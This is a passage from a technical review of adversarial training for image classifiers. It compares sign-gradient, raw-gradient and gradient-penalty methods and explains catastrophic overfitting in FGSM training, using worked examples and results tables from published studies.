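However, an unfair advantage of this kind should also have helped the SGM networks in the augmented settings, where the differences were close to zero. A shared set of images is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, although matched networks may have stayed more alike when trained with augmentation. A description of the attack procedure would have settled the question.

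All the attacks took a single step, and the experiments included no iterative attack such as PGD and no check for gradient masking.

### Whitened images and the meaning of strength

Mosca and Magoulas applied ZCA whitening to the CIFAR images before training, and their pictures of the attacks show perturbations added to the whitened images. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixel values and gives the data roughly the same spread in every direction. An attack strength of 0.1 therefore doesn't correspond to a change of about 25 grey levels out of 255, as it normally would on CIFAR.

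Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Whitening shrinks what they have in common and magnifies the differences between them, and undoing the whitening does the reverse. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.95. If an attack raises both whitened values by 0.1, the original pixels both rise by about 0.035, or nine grey levels. If it raises one whitened value by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the original pixels each move by about 0.006, or between one and two grey levels.

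The same strength can therefore change the photograph by very different amounts, depending on the pattern of signs. No single conversion turns 0.1 into a pixel budget such as 8/255, so the CIFAR results can't be compared directly with those of later defences that report their budgets in pixels.

The results are also difficult to compare with those on other preprocessed data. A convolutional network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with ε = 0.1, while the 2018 control network had an error rate of 48.80% with the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues' preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. Whitening typically gives a standard deviation near 1, which would make the same step half as large relative to the data. Mosca and Magoulas do not report the scale of their whitened images, so it isn't clear how much of the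 gap is due to a weaker attack rather than a more robust network.

The MNIST strengths are easier to interpret. The 2018 paper describes the inputs as raw pixel values without giving their range, but 0 to 1 is much more plausible than 0 to 255. If the range were 0 to 255, a change of 0.2 would be a fifth of one grey level, which could hardly have reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.48% to 61.10%. With a range of 0 to 1, the same change is about 51 grey levels.

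Input scale affects SGM's training rate even more than it affects the attack. Doubling all the input values and halving the first layer's weights would leave the network's outputs unchanged but halve each input gradient. An SGM update with the same λ would also be half as large, while the inputs would be twice as large, so its relative effect would fall to a quarter. A rate of 0.2 on MNIST is therefore not equivalent to a rate of 0.2 on whitened CIFAR images.

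### Tuning and replication

Mosca and Magoulas chose λ = 0.2 "to maximise the robustness to adversarial examples", after experiments that they don't describe. They had 10,000 suitable validation images for each data set, but they don't say whether they used those or the test images. Choosing the rate on the test images would bias the results in SGM's favour, because the rate that scores best on a given set of images does so partly by luck. This bias is unlikely to account for a gain of 15 points, but it could easily account for a few tenths of a point.

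They also do not say which of the eight settings they used to tune λ. If they tuned it on networks without augmentation, a different rate might have worked better for the augmented ones, which would partly explain the missing gain. They could have tested this by tuning λ separately for each setting and reporting the results for every rate tried.

The 2018 paper does not give the batch size or the number of training epochs and does not link to any code, so other researchers would have to fill in these details to repeat the experiments. Web searches found no replication and no later paper that builds on the method, but they did not cover the citation indexes, which might list one. As of August 2024, BIROn, the research repository of Birkbeck, University of London, where both authors worked, listed no follow-up by Mosca. His only later paper there, from 2021, is about forecasting electricity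 demand.

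## What changes when the sign is left out?

Without the sign, the size of each update depends on the size of the input gradient. SGM therefore moves badly classified images a long way and well classified images hardly at all. Most later work on unsigned gradients adds a measure of the input gradient's size to the loss as a penalty, because this has nearly the same effect as training on small gradient steps.

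### Three steps from one gradient

A small change δ to the input raises the loss by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the input gradient. Let ‖g‖ = √(Σᵢ gᵢ²) be the Euclidean length of g. Substituting three different steps for δ gives three different rises in the loss.

| Step | Change to input value i | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | ε sign(gᵢ) | ε Σᵢ \|gᵢ\| |
| Normalised | r gᵢ / ‖g‖ | r ‖g‖ |
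| Raw | λ gᵢ | λ ‖g‖² |

The sign step is the best choice under the usual perturbation budget, while the normalised step is best when the attacker may change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most r. The sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ has length r and points along g.

The raw step has no fixed size, so it can't be the best choice under either limit for every image. It is the best choice when a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2λ) on the change δ replaces the limit. For each input value, the attacker then maximises gᵢδᵢ − δᵢ²/(2λ), and the maximum is at δᵢ = λgᵢ. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, by Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman, uses a quadratic penalty of this kind in place of a hard limit. Under such a penalty, the attacker changes an image only slightly where the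 gradient is small, because the penalty for a large change would exceed the gain.

The difference between the sign step and the normalised step depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across the pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a sign step has a Euclidean length of 55ε. If the gradient entries follow a bell curve, this step raises the loss about 80% as much as a normalised step of the same length. If only one pixel value had a nonzero gradient, the sign step would raise the loss only 1/55 as much, because nearly all its length would come from changing values that don't affect the loss.

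### A worked example

A logistic regression with two inputs shows how the raw gradient step behaves. In this example, the weights are w = (2, −1), the input is x = (0.5, 0.2) and the label is +1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.371. The classifier's probability for the wrong label is 0.310, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.310w = (−0.620, 0.310).

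With λ = 0.2, the raw step changes the input by (−0.124, 0.062). The score falls to 0.490 and the loss rises to 0.478. With ε = 0.2, the sign step changes the input by (−0.2, 0.2), which lowers the score to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.598.

Multiplying the weights by five makes the classifier much more confident but leaves every decision unchanged, because every score keeps its sign. The score at x is now 4, and the probability of the wrong label falls to 0.018.

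| | w = (2, −1) | w = (10, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at x | 0.371 | 0.018 |
| Loss after the raw step, λ = 0.2 | 0.478 | 0.028 |
| Loss after the normalised step, r = 0.2 | 0.532 | 0.158 |
| Loss after the sign step, ε = 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.313 |
| Euclidean length of the raw step | 0.139 | 0.040 |

The weights are five times larger, but the error signal is 17 times smaller, so the raw step shrinks to less than a third of its former length. The sign step doesn't change, because the two gradients have the same signs. The confident classifier would now learn very little from training on the raw step, even though an attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.27 could still change its decision.

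Ordinary training tends to shrink the raw gradient step as the network fits its training images. This is because, once the examples are on the correct side of the decision boundary, cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow.

Misclassified examples receive very large raw steps. With w = (10, −5), the input (0.1, 1.0) has a score of −4 although its label is +1. The raw step changes its first value by −1.96 and its second by +0.98, which takes both far outside the range from 0 to 1. SGM therefore makes its largest updates where they are least needed, on images the classifier already gets wrong, including any with a wrong label.

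In the 2018 experiments on MNIST without augmentation, the convolutional network gained up to 5.8 points under attack, while the fully connected network gained nothing. Fading alone does not explain this difference, because the convolutional network had the higher clean accuracy and so might be expected to receive smaller updates and benefit less.

### One-step methods on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared nine one-step methods of perturbing training images, including two that use the gradient itself instead of its sign. One divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and multiplies by ε, which is the normalised step above. The other divides by the largest absolute entry instead, so the pixel value with the steepest gradient moves by ε and the rest move proportionally less.

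The other methods vary the goal of the step. Some raise the loss for the true or predicted label, and one makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. Two others move the image towards a wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Two controls add random changes. The table gives the accuracy of each network after 90,000 training steps, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

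| Training perturbation | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with predicted label | FGSM | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Towards maximum uncertainty | FGSM | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Towards a random class | FGSM | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
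| Towards the least likely class | FGSM | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Gradient divided by its Euclidean length | Least likely class | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Gradient divided by its largest entry | Least likely class | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Random signs | FGSM | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Random normal noise | FGSM | 76.6% | 38.3% | 34.4% | 31.8% |

The FGSM-trained network scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones because of label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended the two methods that perturb images towards a wrong class.

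Kurakin and colleagues tested the two networks trained with unsigned steps against a different attack from the one used on the undefended network. This attack was a sign step towards the least likely class, and the difference makes it misleading that the unsigned steps appeared to do worse than no defence at ε = 8 and 16. Another of their experiments gives a fairer baseline, because it used the same least-likely-class attack, on networks trained for about 150,000 steps. The ordinary network kept an accuracy of 30.8% at ε = 2 and 29.5% at ε = 16, while a network trained on the least-likely-class step kept 73.5% and 73.9%. Compared with the ordinary network, the unsigned methods were 13 and 21 points more accurate at ε = 2, and 7 and 4.5 points less accurate at ε = 16. The longer training makes this comparison approximate, but it can't explain such a large gap between the unsigned methods and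 the signed one.

Much of the gap may come from the size of the training perturbations rather than their shape. The network in these experiments, Inception v3, normally takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or about 268,000 values. Taken literally, a step of Euclidean length 16 changes a typical value by only 0.03 of a grey level. Training with such steps is almost the same as training on clean images, and the resulting network's accuracy on clean images was identical to the ordinary network's. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry gives bigger changes. If the gradient entries followed a bell curve, the average pixel value would move by about a sixth of ε, or less if a few entries were much larger than the rest.

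The ImageNet comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign, because it does not match the steps for strength. One way to match them would be to choose each ε so that all the perturbations raised the training loss equally. The comparison also leaves out SGM's raw step. Both of its unsigned methods rescale the gradient, so they perturb confident and uncertain images by comparable amounts.

### Between the sign and the gradient

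One argument for dropping the sign is that using it restricts the variety of the training images. With two input values, a sign step from a given image can end only at the four corners of a square around the image. With n values, it can end only at the corners of an n-dimensional cube, unless the gradient for some value is exactly zero. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, blamed this restriction for the weakness of FGSM training, since a network may overfit to perturbations of one particular size.

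Schwinn and colleagues' remedy keeps the sign and adds noise. Training first moves each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes a sign step of ε. The altered images can then fall throughout a region instead of only at its corners. However, the total change to a pixel can reach 2ε, and they acknowledge that this could alter what a person sees in the image. They also found that training on one-step attacks often masked a network's gradients, which left it strong against gradient-based attacks but defenceless against others. To prevent this, they added a layer of learned noise at the input.

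Raw and normalised steps also avoid the corners, because they preserve the relative sizes of the gradient entries. However, the evidence from Schwinn and colleagues concerns added noise, so it supports more varied perturbations but does not show that an unsigned gradient is a good way to produce them.

A step can also fall between the sign and the gradient, moving each value in proportion to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|ᵃ, where the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is the sign step, and at a = 1 it has the direction of the gradient. If two gradient entries are 0.04 and 0.01, a step in the gradient direction moves the first value four times as far as the second, a step with a = 1/2 moves it twice as far, and the sign step moves both equally far.

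Each exponent gives the best first-order step for some limit on the perturbation. For a limit on the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, the exponent is a = 1/(p − 1), so a = 1 for Euclidean distance (p = 2) and a = 1/2 for p = 3. As p grows, the constraint approaches the usual limit on the largest change to any pixel value, and the step approaches FGSM. A developer who expects attackers to keep within that usual limit has a first-order reason to stay near the sign, and would need some other benefit, such as more varied training images, to move away from it.

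### From small steps to a penalty on the gradient

The first-order rises also show what a network learns from each kind of step. Training on an image after a small sign step means lowering approximately

L(θ, x, y) + ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the input gradient. With a normalised step, the penalty is r‖g‖ instead. In both cases, lowering the loss on perturbed images makes the network fit the clean images and flattens the loss around them.

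A raw step gives the squared penalty already derived for SGM, (λ/2)‖g‖². This is half the rise in the table, because the weight update treats the perturbation as constant. The penalties for the sign and normalised steps are not halved, because the sizes of those steps do not depend on the gradient.

The squared penalty pushes hard against large gradients and only weakly against small ones. If the gradient halves, ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| also halves, but (λ/2)‖g‖² falls to a quarter because the raw step shrinks along with the gradient. This suggests why the unsquared sum might work better in a defence against FGSM, since it still rewards further reductions when the gradient is already small.

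Other researchers had already begun adding such a penalty directly to the loss, which Mosca and Magoulas left to future work. A direct penalty does not perturb the images and always uses the current network's gradient, so it avoids SGM's problem of outdated perturbations.

### When the approximation fails

The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, which determines how far from x the gradient remains accurate. In the logistic example with w = (2, −1), the first-order estimate of the rise in loss for a sign step of 0.2 is 0.186, and the true rise is 0.227. With w = (10, −5), the classifier is more confident, and the estimate is 0.054 when the true rise is 0.295. A penalty based on the gradient at x would therefore miss about four fifths of the rise in the second case.

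The same example shows how a network could lower the penalty without becoming more robust. Multiplying the weights by five reduces Σᵢ |gᵢ| from 0.93 to 0.27, yet the smallest change that alters the decision is still 0.267 per input value. The average gradient on clean images is therefore poor evidence of robustness if the network can shrink it by becoming more confident.

Something similar appears to happen in large networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet images. A ten-step PGD attack left 0.25% of them correctly classified. Σᵢ |gᵢ| averaged 0.030 on the images where the attack failed and 3,021 where it succeeded. AutoAttack, which includes a loss unaffected by rescaling the outputs, reduced the accuracy to 0.00%, so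 it also succeeded on the images that had survived PGD.

Finlay and Oberman turn these concerns into a condition for robustness. They measure the loss as the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so it is negative on a correctly classified image and reaches zero when the decision changes. Let m be the distance below zero, G the sum of the absolute gradient entries of this loss, and ω the largest error of the straight-line approximation within the budget ε. No perturbation within the budget can change the decision if

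(m − ω) / G ≥ ε.

Suppose m = 1, G = 20 and ω = 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 0.04, which exceeds a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so the image is safe. If ω rises to 0.6 while the gradient stays the same, the left side falls to 0.02 and the guarantee no longer holds. A robust network therefore needs a large margin m and a small approximation error ω as well as a small gradient. For real networks one can only estimate ω, so the condition is a guide rather than a proof.

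Their analysis also puts a limit on the raw step. If the curvature of the loss is at most C in every direction, the attacker who pays for distance can gain at most

λ‖g‖² / (2(1 − λC)),

provided that λC is less than 1. With λ = 0.2 and C = 1, this is 0.125‖g‖², close to the 0.1‖g‖² of the simple penalty. With C = 4 it is 0.5‖g‖², five times as much, and from C = 5 onwards the formula gives no bound at all. Whether SGM's rate of 0.2 counts as small thus depends on the network and the scale of its inputs.

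Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a different problem. A ReLU outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so an image can have a small gradient while a slightly different image, on the other side of a jump, has a large one.

### Early tests of gradient penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient, which a fresh raw step approximates. They used double backpropagation, in which the first backward pass computes the input gradient and the second computes the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights.

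They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. The networks they compared included an undefended one and one trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images with ε = 0.3. They therefore directly compared an unsigned penalty with FGSM training, a comparison missing from the SGM experiments.

The result depended on which network's gradients the attacker used. The penalised networks held up well against FGSM images made to fool other networks. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better against these images at strengths up to 0.3, and the penalty was generally better beyond that. The penalised networks looked vulnerable to images made with their own gradients, but those images fooled every other network equally well. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best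 results against attacks on the network itself and against images transferred from the other models, except images made to fool the penalised networks.

Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty's strength in a way that favoured this outcome. They took the value that gave the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM images, as long as the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on clean validation images. A value chosen for resistance to direct attacks might have done better against them. SGM's gains may also be on transferred images, since it is unclear which network's gradients Mosca and Magoulas used to make their test images.

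In a pilot study with 11 people, Ross and Doshi-Velez also examined images from attacks that keep changing a digit until the network assigns it a chosen wrong class. Images made to fool a penalised network often looked like the wrong digit. The success of these attacks therefore doesn't clearly show a fault in the network, because a person might make the same mistake.

Finlay and Oberman applied gradient penalties to larger networks and used stronger attacks. They avoided double backpropagation by measuring the slope directly. Their program moves the image a short distance h along a direction d, computes the loss again, and uses

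(L(θ, x + hd, y) − L(θ, x, y)) / h

as an estimate of the gradient's size in that direction. It treats d as fixed when it updates the weights. To defend against a pixel budget, it sets d to the sign of the gradient, scaled to unit length. So the sign step returns here as a measuring device, with h = 0.01, and each value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by only about 0.0002. On CIFAR-10 this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. It has a further advantage, in that the measured difference includes some of the curvature that an exact gradient would leave out.

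The researchers attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other attacks, two of which do not rely on following the local gradient, and counted only the most successful attack on each image. The table gives accuracies calculated from their CIFAR-10 error rates. The penalty is the square of Σᵢ |gᵢ|, and the adversarial training uses seven-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Hours |
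|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |

The penalty raised accuracy at 8/255 from about 1% to 41%, and the results of attacks that don't use gradients make it unlikely that gradient masking explains the gain. But it did not match PGD training. Finlay and Oberman put the difference at about 5%, but their figures show a gap of 12.7 points at 8/255. PGD training at the smaller budget also beat the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns. The penalty's advantage was that training took less than half as long.

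Finlay and Oberman also trained on ImageNet with the squared Euclidean penalty. They measured the share of images whose true class was among the network's top five guesses. At 2/255, the stronger penalty raised this share from about 10% to 47%, but at 8/255 the share was only 4%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

### Smooth activations and ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to adversarial training. They worked with a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that processes an image as a set of patches, and trained it to lower

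0.8 L + 1.2 ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

on clean images, with ε = 4/255 converted to the scale of the network's inputs. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order loss for a sign step. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and compared the result with one trained on three-step PGD from a similar starting point.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
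|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the adversarial accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 and took 63% as long. The gap narrowed at smaller budgets, as expected of a first-order method, although PGD training might have kept a larger lead if it had been aimed at a smaller budget. Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

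The penalty requires less computation than three-step PGD training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for three-step PGD training. Each PGD step therefore adds two passes, so FGSM training, which uses a single step, would need four, one fewer than the penalty. However, the penalty avoids the random starting points that FGSM training often needs to remain stable.

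They attribute the improvement over earlier penalties to the activation function. Swin Transformers use smooth functions such as GeLU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. To test this, they used both methods to train versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their activation functions.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack |
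|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU improved the penalised network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 23 points, but the PGD-trained network's by only one. The penalty requires a second backward pass, which uses the slope of the gradient. Because a ReLU's slope is constant on each side of its corner, this pass does not capture the effect of a unit switching on or off. PGD training does not need the slope of the gradient, because it computes the loss at a displaced image, where some units have already switched.

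Despite the ReLU result, a penalty can work on some ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman used one to obtain useful robustness on CIFAR-10. They measured the slope by comparing two nearby images, which may capture some of the switching that an exact derivative misses. Their data set and penalty strength also differed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training collapsed even on smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient changes drastically early in training. Earlier studies may have reported weak results partly for that reason.

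SGM doesn't use double backpropagation, so the ReLU problem doesn't directly apply to it. Like PGD training, it evaluates the loss at a perturbed image.

### Changing the gradient's direction

Training can also make a network more robust by constraining the direction of its input gradient but not its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges of objects, so they trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradient of a class output with the edges in each image. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the accuracy achieved with PGD training. Penalising gradient size directly worked much better.

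Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, align the gradient with the input image, and do the same for the features in several layers. If the gradient is exactly parallel to the image, a small change at right angles to the image has no first-order effect on the loss. On CIFAR-10 they report gains over adversarial training of up to 24.7 percentage points under FGSM and 15.2 under a version of PGD.

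The theory does not rule out attacks that also change the image along the image's own direction. The alignment was also much weaker on new images, averaging about 0.54 in the first layer on test images compared with about 0.94 on training images, where 1 means parallel. Lin and colleagues used a small network and attacked only those images that all the compared models classified correctly, so their gains are not comparable with results on a full test set.

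### A regulariser without input gradients

All the methods described so far compute an input gradient, whether they use its sign, its values or its length. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026), Johnson and Rim obtain similar information from the forward pass alone.

The method relies on the structure of ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network is a single linear map plus a constant. At each layer, the ReLUs replace negative sums with zeros, and the change this makes to the values is the layer's nonlinear effect at the current image. The training program sends that change through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives one vector of changes to the class outputs for each layer.

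The regulariser multiplies each vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's outputs, and penalises any change from the original prediction. Training then shrinks these vectors. It needs only one backward pass, to update the weights, and no search for a worst-case perturbation.

To check that the expansion identifies relevant directions, Johnson and Rim traced them back to the corresponding directions in input space. Their MNIST network had seven, out of 784. Much of the adversarial effect lay in these seven directions. At one limit on perturbation size, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations cut this to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to about 25.4%.

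The budget is a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, which averages about 9.2 on MNIST. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Budget | Ordinary | New regulariser | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 of image length | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.10 of image length | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 of image length | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
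| 0.10 per pixel value | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the regulariser matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02. This is an undemanding test, because the ordinary network still classifies 98.63% of the images correctly in that range. At larger budgets, which are more informative, the regulariser does substantially better than ordinary training but clearly worse than PGD training, especially when the attacker has a pixel budget. Johnson and Rim attribute this deficit to large perturbations switching many units, so that the linear description no longer holds.

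An epoch with the regulariser took 12.7 seconds, about as long as an epoch of training with 2.8 PGD steps and a ninth as long as one with 40. One-step methods such as FGSM training are still faster. The experiments cover only MNIST. Johnson and Rim chose the best of 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy, so the small differences in the table could change in a repeat run.

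## How does the benefit depend on step size?

In FGSM training, a longer step makes the network more robust up to a point, but past that point the robustness almost completely disappears. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this happens just above a step of 10/255. No comparable curve exists for SGM, because Mosca and Magoulas published robustness results for only one input learning rate.

### Step size, budget and attack strength

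The tester chooses the attack strength, which limits how far a test image may move from its original. The training budget sets the same kind of limit for training images. The training step size, α, is the length of the sign step taken within that budget. Plain FGSM training sets α equal to the budget, and testers usually attack at the same strength, so the three values are often equal.

The step size α and the perturbation limit ε differ in the random-start version of FGSM training that Wong and colleagues used. This version moves each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, computes the input gradient at the shifted image, moves each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clips the result to within ε of the original. For example, if ε = 8 and α = 10 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 with a positive gradient ends at 125 when its random start is 115. When its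 random start is 123, the step takes it to 133 and clipping brings it back to 128.

SGM's input learning rate multiplies the gradient rather than fixing a distance, so it is not one of these quantities. Mosca and Magoulas kept it at 0.2 throughout, and the four strengths they tested were attack strengths.

### The sweep on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255. They trained three networks for 30 epochs at each step size. Accuracy under PGD rose with the step size up to 10/255, but was 0% for steps above 11/255.

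The table gives the exact figures they published for four settings. Their PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy, which is highest in the last row. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to the best value, 10/255, adds two points of robust accuracy, but increasing it slightly further loses all 46 points.

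Results can also vary greatly between runs. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks with an earlier random-start method, which moves each pixel value up or down by exactly 0.15 and then takes a step of 0.15. PGD accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a single run could have been a misleading guide to the method. Doubling the step to 0.30 did not help (26.53%). Drawing the start evenly from the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%, and combining that start with the longer step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

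### How training collapses

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network keeps or improves its accuracy on FGSM images while its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, usually within an epoch or two.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10 test images during plain FGSM training with a step and budget of 8/255. Until about epoch 23 of 30, FGSM found perturbations nearly as harmful as those found by PGD, and the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then accuracy under PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The latter figure is close to the network's accuracy on clean images, so the FGSM step had stopped making images harder to classify.

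This happens because the loss changes shape between the original image and the end of the step. Suppose there are two classes, so the network misclassifies an image when the loss exceeds 0.69. This invented example follows the loss on one image as the image moves along the FGSM direction, with distance measured in grey levels.

| Distance moved | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the collapse | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
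| Loss after the collapse | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Training with a step of 8 measures the loss only at the end of the step, shown in the last column. The weight updates have lowered the loss there from 0.62 to 0.30, but they have done so by bending the loss, which now peaks halfway along the step. FGSM misses this peak because it takes the full step at once. PGD moves two levels at a time, so it stops at the peak and fools the network.

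The training loss then does not correct the error, because the program keeps producing perturbations that the network handles easily and no training image reaches the peak. Wong and colleagues found signs of this in the perturbations. On a robust network, PGD tends to change pixel values by the full budget, but on a collapsed network it changes more of them by less.

The curve in the last row is 0.30 + 0.40t − 0.05t², where t is the distance moved. FGSM relies on the linear term, and the quadratic term comes from the curvature. At a distance of 8, both terms have size 3.2 and cancel out. At a distance of 4, the linear term adds 1.6 and the quadratic term subtracts only 0.8. Halving the step halves the linear term but quarters the quadratic term, so FGSM finds a much better perturbation with a step of 4 than with a step of 8.

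Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a copy shifted randomly within the budget. It equals 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Alignment was already 0.85 in the untrained network, which explains why FGSM training works at first. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

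Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters collapsed at about epoch 6 when trained with a budget of 10/255. One filter had become a type of edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Such a filter outputs almost nothing in smooth parts of an image, but a little noise switches on many of its ReLUs and changes the gradient. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in the deeper network.

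*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a more recent account, based on what the network learns from the perturbation. It likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that a network responds to the pattern instead of the image. Here the trigger would be the FGSM perturbation. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, where networks also became more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. The two accounts are compatible, since a network that reacts specially to one perturbation must have a loss that changes sharply around it.

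### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. Schwinn and colleagues added noise for the same reason.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel value to the edge of the budget. This restricted the training images as much as plain FGSM does, yet the network reached 50.64% PGD accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. So a lack of variety can't explain why plain FGSM training fails.

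They argued that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation. For a random start within ε, a step of α and clipping, the mean squared change to a pixel value is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε), for α between 0 and 2ε.

The square root of this gives a typical change. With a budget of 8/255, it can be set beside the results of the sweep.

| Random-start step size | Typical change to a pixel value | PGD accuracy |
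|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| 12/255 | 7.6/255 | 0% |
| 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 moves every value to the edge of the budget, regardless of where it started. The perturbation is then as long as in plain FGSM training, and the training fails in the same way.

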